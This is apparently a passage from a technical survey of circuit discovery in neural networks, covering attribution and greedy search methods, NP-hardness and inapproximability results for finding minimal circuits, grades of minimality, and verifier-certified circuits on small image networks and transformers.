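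They also tested circuits for typographic attacks, in which text added to a picture misleads the model. Suppressing the attack's direction in the circuit's components cut the success rate for large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. The method's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

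### A circuit with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit for most behaviours, so a high score can't show that a method found it. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) study a network for which theory predicts the circuit. They trained a graph neural network to compute shortest distances from a source. This kind of network takes a graph as input and repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbours.

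The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this problem by repeatedly applying

d(v) ← minimum over neighbours u of [d(u) + length of the edge from u to v].

Each layer of the network already takes a minimum over neighbours, so the network only has to learn the addition. Earlier theoretical work proved that training this kind of network with a sparsity penalty leads it to implement Bellman-Ford, and predicted that an optimal circuit for two steps of the algorithm would have 10 parameters.

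The trained network's computation graph has 18,240 edges between neurons. He and colleagues made corrupted inputs by setting all lengths to zero and swapping the starting values of the source and the other points. They scored the edges with EAP and with EAP-IG, then built the circuit from complete paths between input and output, choosing for each high-scoring edge the path with the largest total score. Both scoring methods recovered exactly the 10 predicted parameters. Alone, this circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it from the network raised the error to about 21,871.

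This is a clear success, but on an easy problem. The sparsity penalty had already shrunk most of the unnecessary weights, and ranking edges by the size of their weights found the same circuit. Ranking them by the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight was the only method that failed. On a less sparse network trained for seven graph algorithms, the results were nearly reversed. Ranking by weight size did worst on most tasks, and ranking by gradient often beat EAP and EAP-IG.

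The same approach uncovered a shortcut in a network trained both to find shortest distances and to decide which points are reachable. The circuit had 11 edges and no separate procedure for reachability. Instead, it multiplied the network's internal distance by a negative number, added a constant, and used the result as the reachability answer. The network had perfect reachability accuracy on the test set, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the shortcut.

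In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They searched for circuits with beam search, which keeps several partial circuits at each step instead of only the best one. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping 11 neurons and setting all other MLP neurons to zero preserved 95% of the probability of "eat". In 15 further examples, 14 circuits reached 95% within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Attention still ran normally, so these are not standalone circuits. The true circuits are also unknown, even though the neurons are unusually clear.

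### Why these methods are heuristics

None of these search methods has a bound on how much larger its circuit can be than the smallest faithful one. Finding the smallest faithful circuit exactly is computationally hard, as the next section explains, but the lack of a bound also follows from how each method works.

Greedy removal can return a circuit arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. Suppose a network gives the right answer if unit S is on, or if 100 other units are all on, and all 101 units are on for the clean prompt. If the algorithm tests S first, it removes S, because the other 100 units still produce the right answer. It then keeps all 100, because removing any one of them would make the answer wrong. The smallest circuit has one unit and the algorithm's has 100, and the same argument works for any number in place of 100.

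Hadad and colleagues show that the algorithm can reach a circuit from which no single part can be removed if it keeps passing through the remaining parts, but the number of tests then grows with the square of the graph's size. Even then, removing two parts together might leave a faithful circuit. A later section covers their certified version of greedy search. ACDC also applies its threshold to each removal separately, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

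Attribution methods choose edges with high individual scores, but the effect of removing several edges isn't the sum of their separate effects. The integer program in the benchmark table can therefore maximise the total score and still return a poor circuit. Mask training measures the combined effect of all the edges it removes, but its loss has many local optima, and the final circuit depends on where training starts and how heavily the loss penalises edges. CircuitLasso's loss has no local minima that aren't also global, and its solver provably gets close to the minimum. But that minimum is the best trade-off between prediction error and sparse coefficients, which isn't the smallest faithful circuit.

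A better search can't help if the score ranks the wrong circuit highest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) separates search problems from scoring problems by examining whether a score can rank the worse of two circuits above the better one when both are available and are the same size.

### Would submodularity give a bound?

Greedy algorithms do have strong guarantees for submodular functions, which are functions with diminishing returns. If F(S) is the value of a set S, submodularity means that adding a part v to a small set A helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains A:

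F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

*Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (2018) states two classic results. If adding parts never lowers F, a greedy algorithm that adds the most helpful part at each step reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value for any set of that size. If F takes whole-number values and the goal is to reach a target value with as few parts as possible, the greedy set has at most 1 + ln w times as many parts as the smallest set that reaches the target, where w is the highest value of any single part. For example, if F were faithfulness in whole percentage points and no part scored above 20 alone, the greedy circuit would be at most four times the size of the smallest one.

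This guarantee would be very useful for circuits, but faithfulness is not submodular in general, and ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, Edge Pruning, DiscoGP and CircuitLasso don't rely on it. In the AND network from the first section, restoring either A or B alone has no effect, but restoring both switches C on, so B adds more after A than before it. The same happens along any path of two edges, because restoring an edge into a component doesn't help until there is also an edge out of it. Adding a part to a circuit can also lower its faithfulness, because some components push the output away from the right answer.

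For some problems, a weaker assumption than submodularity still gives the greedy algorithm a guarantee. The submodularity ratio γ is the ratio of the sum of the parts' separate gains to their joint gain. If γ is below 1, the greedy guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−γ). In the AND network, the separate gains are zero, so γ and the guarantee are both zero.

*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) obtains a useful version of this bound for compressing a network. Its method chooses which neurons to keep in one layer and refits the next layer's weights to make up for the missing ones. This turns the problem into linear regression, for which γ is positive under suitable conditions on the activations. However, computing the paper's lower bound on γ is NP-hard. The result doesn't apply to circuit discovery, because refitting changes the weights, and a circuit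 has to explain the network with its original weights.

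## How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues prove that most exact versions of finding the smallest circuit have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. They also rule out several kinds of fast approximation.

They study MLPs with ReLU neurons and a final step that turns the output into 0 or 1. Their circuits are standalone sets of neurons, with all the connections among them, and always include the input and output neurons.

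### Five kinds of question

A small network can illustrate each question. Its input neuron feeds neurons A and B, which both feed C, and C feeds the output. All weights are 1, all biases are 0, and the output is 1 if C is above zero. On input 1, either A or B alone is enough to make C positive. The examples below leave out the input and output neurons.

- Sufficient circuit: a set of neurons that gives the network's output by itself. A and C form one, and so do B and C.
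- Necessary circuit: a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. C alone qualifies, and so do A and B together.
- Circuit ablation: a set whose removal changes the output. Removing C does this, and so does removing both A and B.
- Circuit patching: a set that switches the output to its value on another input when it takes its values from that input. Patching A from input 1 into a run on input 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.
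- Circuit robustness: given a set H and a number k, does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons in H? If H contains A and B, the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2.

In this network the necessary circuits and the ablation sets are the same, but in other networks they can differ. Suppose neuron E keeps neuron D off, and D would otherwise switch C off. Removing E changes the output, but removing D as well restores it. E alone is therefore an ablation set but not a necessary circuit, because the network has a sufficient circuit that doesn't contain E. The definition of a necessary circuit also makes sense only for hidden neurons, since every circuit contains the output neuron.

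Adolfi and colleagues also consider clamping, which fixes neurons at a chosen value instead of removing them.

### One input or every input

Each question has a local version, about one known input or a finite set of them, and a global version, about every possible input. For example, suppose a network always outputs 1 because one neuron fires when x = 1 and another fires when x = 0. On the input x = 1, the first neuron is a sufficient circuit, but a global circuit needs both neurons.

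The table shows how hard each question is when the researcher sets a limit on the number of neurons. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, and coNP is the same for "no" answers. For robustness, the proof of a "no" answer is a single set of neurons whose removal changes the output. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. "Second level" means the class one level above NP.

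| Question | One input | All inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find an ablation or clamping set | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a patching set | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit (no size limit) | Polynomial time | Open |

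A heuristic might find a good circuit by chance if the network has many of them, so it matters that counting them is also hard.

A computer can quickly translate any NP-complete problem into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and SAT solvers often work well on large formulas. The global sufficient-circuit problem has no such quick translation unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is no harder than NP, which few researchers believe.

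Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a circuit matches the network on a test set but not elsewhere. These illusions can also occur when circuits are easy to find. In the example with x, both circuits are trivial to find, but the local one still fails on the other input.

### The proof in a small case

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k nodes that are all joined to one another. It turns the graph into a network in which only a clique can give a small enough circuit. Take a graph with four nodes and four edges, and let k = 3, so that the clique is a triangle. The network has ten neurons:

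1. One input neuron, which is 1.
2. One neuron for each node. Each receives the input with weight 1, so each outputs 1.
3. One neuron for each edge. It adds the values from the edge's two nodes and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both node neurons are present.
4. One output neuron, which adds the edge neurons and subtracts 2. The final output is 1 if the result is above zero, so at least three edge neurons must fire.

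The whole network outputs 1 because 4 − 2 is above zero. In a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons, the input, the output and three edge neurons take up five places, which leaves room for three node neurons.

If the edges are ab, bc, ac and cd, the circuit can keep the nodes a, b and c and the three edges between them. If the edges form the square ab, bc, cd and da, any three of them touch all four nodes, so the smallest circuit has nine neurons. An algorithm that solved the circuit problem would therefore also determine whether the graph has a triangle.

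The same construction works for cliques of any size k, with a limit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. Triangles are easy to find, but the general clique problem is NP-hard, so finding a circuit within the limit is NP-hard too. Each clique of size k matches exactly one circuit within the limit, so counting the circuits is as hard as counting the cliques.

### Shallow networks and small circuits

A hard problem can become manageable if some quantity in it is always small. Suppose we only want circuits of ten neurons in a network of 1,000. Testing every set of ten would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tests, while an algorithm whose running time was 2¹⁰ × 1,000 would need only about a million steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time may grow very quickly with the small quantity, but only as a fixed power of the network's size.

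Limiting the circuit's size or the network's depth doesn't make the sufficient-circuit problem tractable in this sense. The network in the clique construction always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and weights of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits in shallow networks could therefore be used to find small cliques quickly in enormous graphs. Complexity theorists assume that this is impossible. Their assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], plays the same role here as P ≠ NP does for ordinary polynomial time.

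Limiting both depth and width helps only because it limits the network's total number of neurons, which makes it possible to try every set of them.

The results for robustness are more encouraging, because a researcher can test a small set H by removing each of its subsets in turn and running the network each time, however large the network is. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets. The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" in Llama-3.1 8B have only 64, and Shilov and colleagues ablated all of them. For the global version, Adolfi and colleagues' proof also requires the number of input neurons to be small, although their discussion mentions only H.

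### Which approximations are impossible

The paper's summary table puts nearly all the hard optimisation problems under one label, "inapproximable", but the proofs establish different things for different problems.

| Problem | What no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest sufficient circuit | A size within any percentage of the minimum that we choose; any fixed additive error | P ≠ NP |
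| Smallest ablation, clamping or patching set | Any fixed ratio | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Smallest necessary circuit | Any fixed ratio | P ≠ NP |
| Largest k for which the network is robust | Any fixed additive error | P ≠ NP |

For sufficient circuits, the proof excludes a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a family of algorithms that can get within any chosen margin of the smallest size, such as 10% or 1%, given enough computing time for that margin. So there is some margin that no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve. But the proof can't exclude an algorithm whose circuits are never more than twice the smallest size, because its networks come from graphs in which every node has an edge, and such a network is always less than twice as large as its smallest sufficient circuit.

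A fixed additive error is impossible for the same reason. Suppose an algorithm always came within five neurons of the minimum. Its error would be at most 1% whenever the smallest circuit had 500 neurons or more. We could find any smaller circuit by trying every set of fewer than 500 neurons, which takes polynomial time, though far too long to be practical. The same argument works for any percentage error, so the algorithm would give us an approximation scheme.

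This proof seems to require that every neuron in a circuit receive a connection from another neuron in it, but the definition of a circuit doesn't include this rule. Some neurons in the construction have a positive bias and fire without any input. Without the rule, a circuit could drop the neurons that feed them, and we could no longer infer anything about the original graph problem from the circuit's size. The clique proof doesn't have this difficulty, so NP-hardness holds either way.

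The results for ablation, clamping and patching are stronger. Their proofs start from the dominating set problem, which asks for the fewest nodes such that every other node is next to one of them. In the ablation proof, the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output is the same size as the smallest dominating set. Any approximation ratio for ablation would therefore carry over to dominating sets, where no fixed ratio, whether 2 or 100, is possible.

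Adolfi and colleagues also argue that, under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can be right in all but a small number of cases, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can be right with high probability, and no algorithm can be both always right and usually fast. They only sketch the argument.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

In a smallest sufficient circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that removing it changes the circuit's output. Adolfi and colleagues propose asking for much less. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point. A binary search finds one quickly:

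1. Put the neurons in any order, for example with the least important first according to their gradients.
2. Start from two facts: the network passes the test if we remove nothing, and fails if we remove everything.
3. Remove the first half of the list and run what is left. If it passes, the change from pass to fail must come later in the list. If it fails, there must be a change earlier.
4. Keep halving the interval until it contains one neuron. Removing everything before this neuron passes, and removing the neuron as well fails.

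The search returns the circuit that remained just before the failure. The neuron whose removal caused the failure is this circuit's breaking point. The search takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. A similar search finds quasi-minimal patching sets.

A quasi-minimal circuit can still contain many superfluous neurons. Suppose only one neuron, S, matters in a network of 1,000. If S comes last in the order, the search returns S alone. If S comes first, removing it breaks the network at once, so the search returns all 1,000 neurons, though 999 are superfluous.

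Adolfi and colleagues use this idea to explain why greedy methods such as ACDC have a mixed record. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing because they reproduce the behaviour and have a part that clearly matters, but they can also contain superfluous parts, fail on new inputs, and vary a lot with the task and the settings.

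Greedy methods usually do more than they can guarantee. ACDC tests every component, while the binary search tests only a handful of sets. If adding neurons to a working circuit never breaks it, one full greedy pass with an exact test leaves a circuit that breaks if any one neuron is removed. The next section covers this and stronger grades of minimality. The hardness result for minimal circuits applies only when there is a limit on circuit size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm exists for finding a minimal circuit of any size.

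### Would a trained network be this hard?

As with partitioning, these are worst-case results, and training might never produce networks like those in the proofs. The enormous number of possible circuits doesn't by itself make the search hard. A graph with 100 nodes and every possible edge has 10¹⁹⁶ spanning trees (sets of edges that connect all the nodes without a loop), yet if each edge has a weight, a simple algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total weight almost immediately. Adolfi and colleagues also make this point, and their quasi-minimal problems are another example of a huge search space with a fast algorithm.

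Hadad and colleagues link finding the smallest circuit to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each of several sets. This problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it efficiently.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Their main example is redundancy, which would help because a heuristic is more likely to find a circuit if there are many of them. But those circuits would be competing explanations of the same behaviour. They argue that the evidence so far is against such structure, since current heuristics often give conflicting results and return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They also defend worst-case analysis as the right place to start while so little is known about trained networks.

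Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a heuristic can fail from noisy scores or too few prompts even if the underlying problem is easy. In at least one counterexample, the network trained on shortest paths, standard attribution methods recovered exactly the circuit that theory predicted. That network was unusually sparse, so the result doesn't show that circuits in language models are easy to find. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to identify a property of trained weights that makes the search easier and then prove that an algorithm can exploit it.

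Finding the smallest circuit stays hard in the worst case even if the circuit's output only has to be close to the network's. This is because when every output is 0 or 1, a tolerance below 1 still requires exact agreement. A tolerance could still make the search easier on real networks with continuous outputs, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying this.

### The same questions about inputs

This line of work began with explanations of a model's inputs. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, wanted a precise version of the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. They counted one kind of model as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions belong to an easier complexity class. Their questions concern a single yes-or-no decision:

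- What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are? (They call such a set a sufficient reason.)
- If we fix some of the input values, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"?

They compared MLPs with perceptrons (single neurons with a threshold) and with a type of decision diagram that generalises decision trees.

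| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

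Questions about MLPs are never easier to answer than the same questions about the two simpler models, which fits the common belief that MLPs are harder to interpret. Neither simpler model is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which also depends on the person reading the explanation.

Adolfi and colleagues adapted this MLP model to ask about neurons instead of inputs. They also strengthened one of the earlier results by showing that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. This is compatible with the evidence Barceló and colleagues had found that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones, because a problem can be hard for shallow networks and even harder for deep ones.

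*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines when a system can do without one of its inputs. An input is unnecessary if the remaining inputs determine the system's best action, including any ties, in every permitted situation. Checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete when a compact program defines the system. In essence, the proof uses a system with a switch as one of its inputs. The system always accepts when the switch is off, but when it is on, the system accepts only if a logical formula about the other inputs is true. The switch is unnecessary only if the formula is true for every setting of the other inputs, and checking that is coNP-complete.

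If every combination of inputs can occur, there is only one smallest set that preserves the decisions. It consists of every input that can change a decision while the others stay fixed. Deciding whether this set is within a given size limit is also coNP-complete. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several smallest sets. For example, if two sensors always agree, the system can keep either one. The researcher then has to choose a set as well as check it, and the problem becomes complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like the global sufficient-circuit problem.

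Simas also shows how much the answer can depend on which inputs are considered. A decision tree classified handwritten digits from 16 blocks of each image, with four possible values for each block. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Many of these combinations look nothing like handwriting, so the larger number matters only if the classifier might receive them. Checking them all was feasible because the tree had only 121 leaves and the method could compare leaves instead of images, a shortcut that isn't available for an arbitrary neural network.

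The argument with the switch also works for a neuron inside a network. Suppose one hidden neuron always fires and forces the output to 1, while the other neurons compute a logical formula. One run shows whether the network still outputs 1 on a given input without that neuron. But removing the neuron preserves the output on every input only if the formula is always true. If greedy removal had to preserve the output on every input, its first step would therefore require solving a coNP-hard problem.

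## Circuits with proved guarantees

In the worst case, no efficient method can check that a circuit matches its network on every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's framework checks the match only in small regions around chosen inputs, and only for networks small enough for existing verification software. Each region contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot give the same assurance.

### Agreement over a region

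A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds across the whole range. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which bounds the output by enclosing each nonlinear function between straight lines. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and bounds each separately. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

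The researchers define two kinds of agreement between a circuit and its network:

- **Input robustness:** for every input z in the region, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's, while the units outside the circuit keep fixed values such as zero. The region contains every image whose pixels all differ by at most ε from those of a chosen image.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit runs on one fixed image x, while the outside units take any combination of values that some input in the region would give them. For every such combination, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's output on x.

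For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first neuron. At x = 0.99 the second neuron is off, so the circuit and the network agree exactly. But between 0.97 and 1.01 they differ by up to 0.1, so the circuit isn't input-robust if δ is 0.05. It isn't patching-robust at 0.99 either, because the second neuron's value can reach 0.01 in this region, which adds 0.1 to the output.

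Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single model. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. In the example, that difference is 10·ReLU(x − 1).

For patching robustness, the first half, the full network, receives an input z that ranges over the region, and the second half, the circuit, receives x. Extra connections copy the values of the units outside the circuit from the first half to the second. The verifier compares the circuit's output with the network's known output on x. With a three-part model, the verifier can check both kinds of robustness at once.

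### Four grades of minimality

A small logical network separates four meanings of "minimal". It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts. Its output is the XOR of the parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The parts are:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The two identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its parts is also x₂ for every input.

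| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why the example fails the next grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one part whose removal breaks it | v₁, v₆ | v₆ can go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone is smaller |
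| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | – |

Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of its five parts changes the output. The pair v₁ and v₆ is a better example because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

### When greedy removal is enough

In the XOR network, greedy removal can only remove v₆, whatever order it uses. It then stops with five parts, although one would be enough. The trouble is that adding a part can break a faithful circuit, as when v₂ joins v₁. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding parts never turns a pass into a fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. The proof is short:

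1. Suppose the pass returns a circuit C, but a smaller circuit S inside C is also faithful.
2. Choose a part p that is in C but not in S.
3. When the algorithm tested p, the current circuit contained all of C. The algorithm kept p, so removing it must have broken that circuit.
4. But the circuit without p still contained all of S. Since S is faithful and adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit, the circuit without p was faithful too, which contradicts step 3.

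Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test of input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies replacement values must contain the region of inputs. Second, if one input in the region gives some units certain values and another input gives other units certain values, a single input in the region must produce both sets of values.

When a unit is added to the circuit, it keeps the value it computes instead of receiving a replacement value. Under these conditions, the computed value was already one of the possible replacements, so the larger circuit can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't. The larger circuit therefore passes whenever the smaller one does.

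The second condition is extremely restrictive. In a layered network, the values in the first layer determine those in the second. If every combination of first-layer values had to be possible with every second-layer value, each second-layer unit could have only one value. The condition therefore fails if any unit beyond the first layer changes within the region. The output neurons in the paper's MNIST network count as units, so the network's output would have to be constant across the region. The test could still be monotonic on a particular network, but that doesn't follow from this theorem.

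A stricter test would avoid the problem. Layer by layer, we could compute an interval for each unit that must contain its value whenever all earlier values lie in their own intervals. Each unit outside the circuit could then take any value in its interval, independently of the others. A unit added to the circuit would always compute a value that the test already allowed, so the test would be monotonic. But the smallest circuit that passes it might be much larger.

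Simpler measures can also fail to be monotonic in practice. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (*Certified Circuits*, 2026) tested circuits that kept different shares of an image classifier's channels. As the circuits grew, their accuracy on the target class rose to a peak and then fell, which the researchers attribute to competing or spurious features.

### A lower bound on circuit size

Even a subset-minimal circuit can be far from the smallest. In the earlier example, where either unit S alone or 100 other units together are enough, greedy removal can return the 100 units.

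To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal makes the full network fail the test. If the test is monotonic, a circuit is faithful exactly when it shares at least one part with every blocking set:

- If a circuit shares nothing with some blocking set, it lies entirely within what remains after that set is gone. The remainder is unfaithful, so the circuit must be unfaithful too. Otherwise, adding parts to it would have broken it.
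- If a circuit is unfaithful, everything outside it is a blocking set, and the circuit shares nothing with that set.

The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that contains at least one unit from every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set. In the example, no single unit is a blocking set, but S forms one with any of the other 100 units. The smallest set that contains a unit from each of these 100 pairs is S alone. Finding the pairs requires testing 101 single units and 5,050 pairs, while trying every possible circuit would take 2¹⁰¹ tests.

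A complete list of blocking sets is usually too long to compute, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of faithful circuits. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each set on the list, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection of parts that does. If that collection has 12 parts and the greedy circuit has 14, the smallest faithful circuit has 12, 13 or 14.

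The bound can also prove that a circuit is optimal. If the greedy circuit has exactly 12 parts, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If the 12-part hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest faithful circuit, even if the greedy circuit is larger.

Without monotonicity, the bound can be far too high. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so the algorithm would list each of them as a blocking set. The smallest set that intersects all five blocking sets is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which passes the faithfulness test. The method would therefore certify a five-part circuit as the smallest, although v₁ alone is faithful.

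### Experiments on small image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four networks. Three classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, uses pictures of the runway to predict a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The units are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three.

Each search looks for a circuit that works on three images, which come from one class in the classification tasks. Greedy removal was run with two tests. The sampling version compares the circuit with the network only on the three images, while the certified version requires a proof for the regions around them. Both versions set units outside the circuit to zero. The table shows averages over at least 100 searches per network.

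| Network | Units | ε | Sampling: circuit size | Sampling: share robust | Certified: circuit size | Certified: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction. On MNIST, certification adds about three neurons and takes about 2,000 times as long as the sampling search, which needs 0.3 seconds. The circuits from sampling do badly partly because that search uses only the original three images. A search that also tried adversarial images, which are altered to cause the largest possible disagreement, would be a fairer comparison and might close much of the gap, but it wouldn't provide a proof.

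The guarantee is fairly loose. For the classifiers, it covers only the logit of the correct class, which may differ from the network's by up to 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 for GTSRB. The other logits can change by any amount, so a certified circuit may predict a different class. When the researchers required all ten MNIST logits to stay within 4 of the network's, the certified circuits grew to 28.1 neurons on average. They averaged 28.8 neurons when the researchers kept the original condition but increased ε to 0.05. Circuits this large keep more than 80% of the network, so they don't simplify it much.

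For patching robustness, the comparison is with greedy searches that replace outside units with zeros or averages.

| Network | Zeros: size | Zeros: share robust | Averages: size | Averages: share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
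| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

On MNIST, the certified circuits are the smallest of the three, probably because their replacement values come from images almost identical to the one under test. If the region shrank to that single image, every unit outside the circuit would keep its normal value, and even an empty circuit would pass. The certified circuits average 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 23.2 at ε = 0.05. Passing with replacement values from quite different images would be better evidence that the circuit itself produces the output. On CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was only 0.1, all three methods kept about nine tenths of the filters.

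Hadad and colleagues tested the hitting-set method on 50 MNIST images, one at a time, and required both kinds of robustness. They looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, checking as many as 6,579 sets per image. No circuit from the other searches was smaller than the method's lower bound for that image. Some greedy circuits matched the bound, and some hitting sets passed the robustness test.

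These circuits would be provably optimal if the test were monotonic, but nobody has shown that it is for this network. Adding neurons back to certified circuits and verifying them again could directly reveal violations of monotonicity. The bound also depends on how the method treats checks that time out, which the paper doesn't specify. If the method counts an undecided removal as breaking the network, the bound could be too high.

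### Proofs for language models

The certified CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take more than 15 days. The actual time would be much longer, because GPT-2 small is far larger than the CIFAR-10 network and transformers are still hard for verifiers to handle.

One way around this is to change the model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started from a model the size of GPT-2 small, with some of the nonlinear functions replaced by simpler ones. Somani removed the normalisation steps, replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs, and then trained only the weights that carry the programs' results. This produced a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. For a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that the circuit always chooses correctly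 and that each edge is necessary on at least some of the prompts, so the circuit is locally minimal for this set.

Another proof shows that the choice between the two marks survives small changes to the final residual stream. Without normalisation, the logits depend linearly on the stream. If u is the difference between the two marks' output vectors, changing each coordinate of the stream by at most ε can reduce the correct mark's logit lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. The smallest change that could reverse any of the 1,280 choices is about 0.015 per coordinate.

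Somani states that these proofs apply to the rebuilt model, not the original. The approach also doesn't guarantee a small circuit. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, the only exact circuit Somani found kept all 144 attention heads.

Researchers can also prove narrower properties of an unmodified model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. They tried to prove that each head's strongest attention stays on the same token when every coordinate of the token embeddings changes by up to 0.0005. On 60 IOI prompts, the proof succeeded every time for one head but only once for the other. With unchanged embeddings, the second head attended mainly to the expected token on only 36 of the prompts.

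These regions are too small to contain any other actual prompt, since even a change of 0.001 is only about 3% of the distance to the nearest real token. A success therefore provides little evidence about how the head behaves on different sentences. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error by sampling, with a safety margin, so those results aren't complete proofs.

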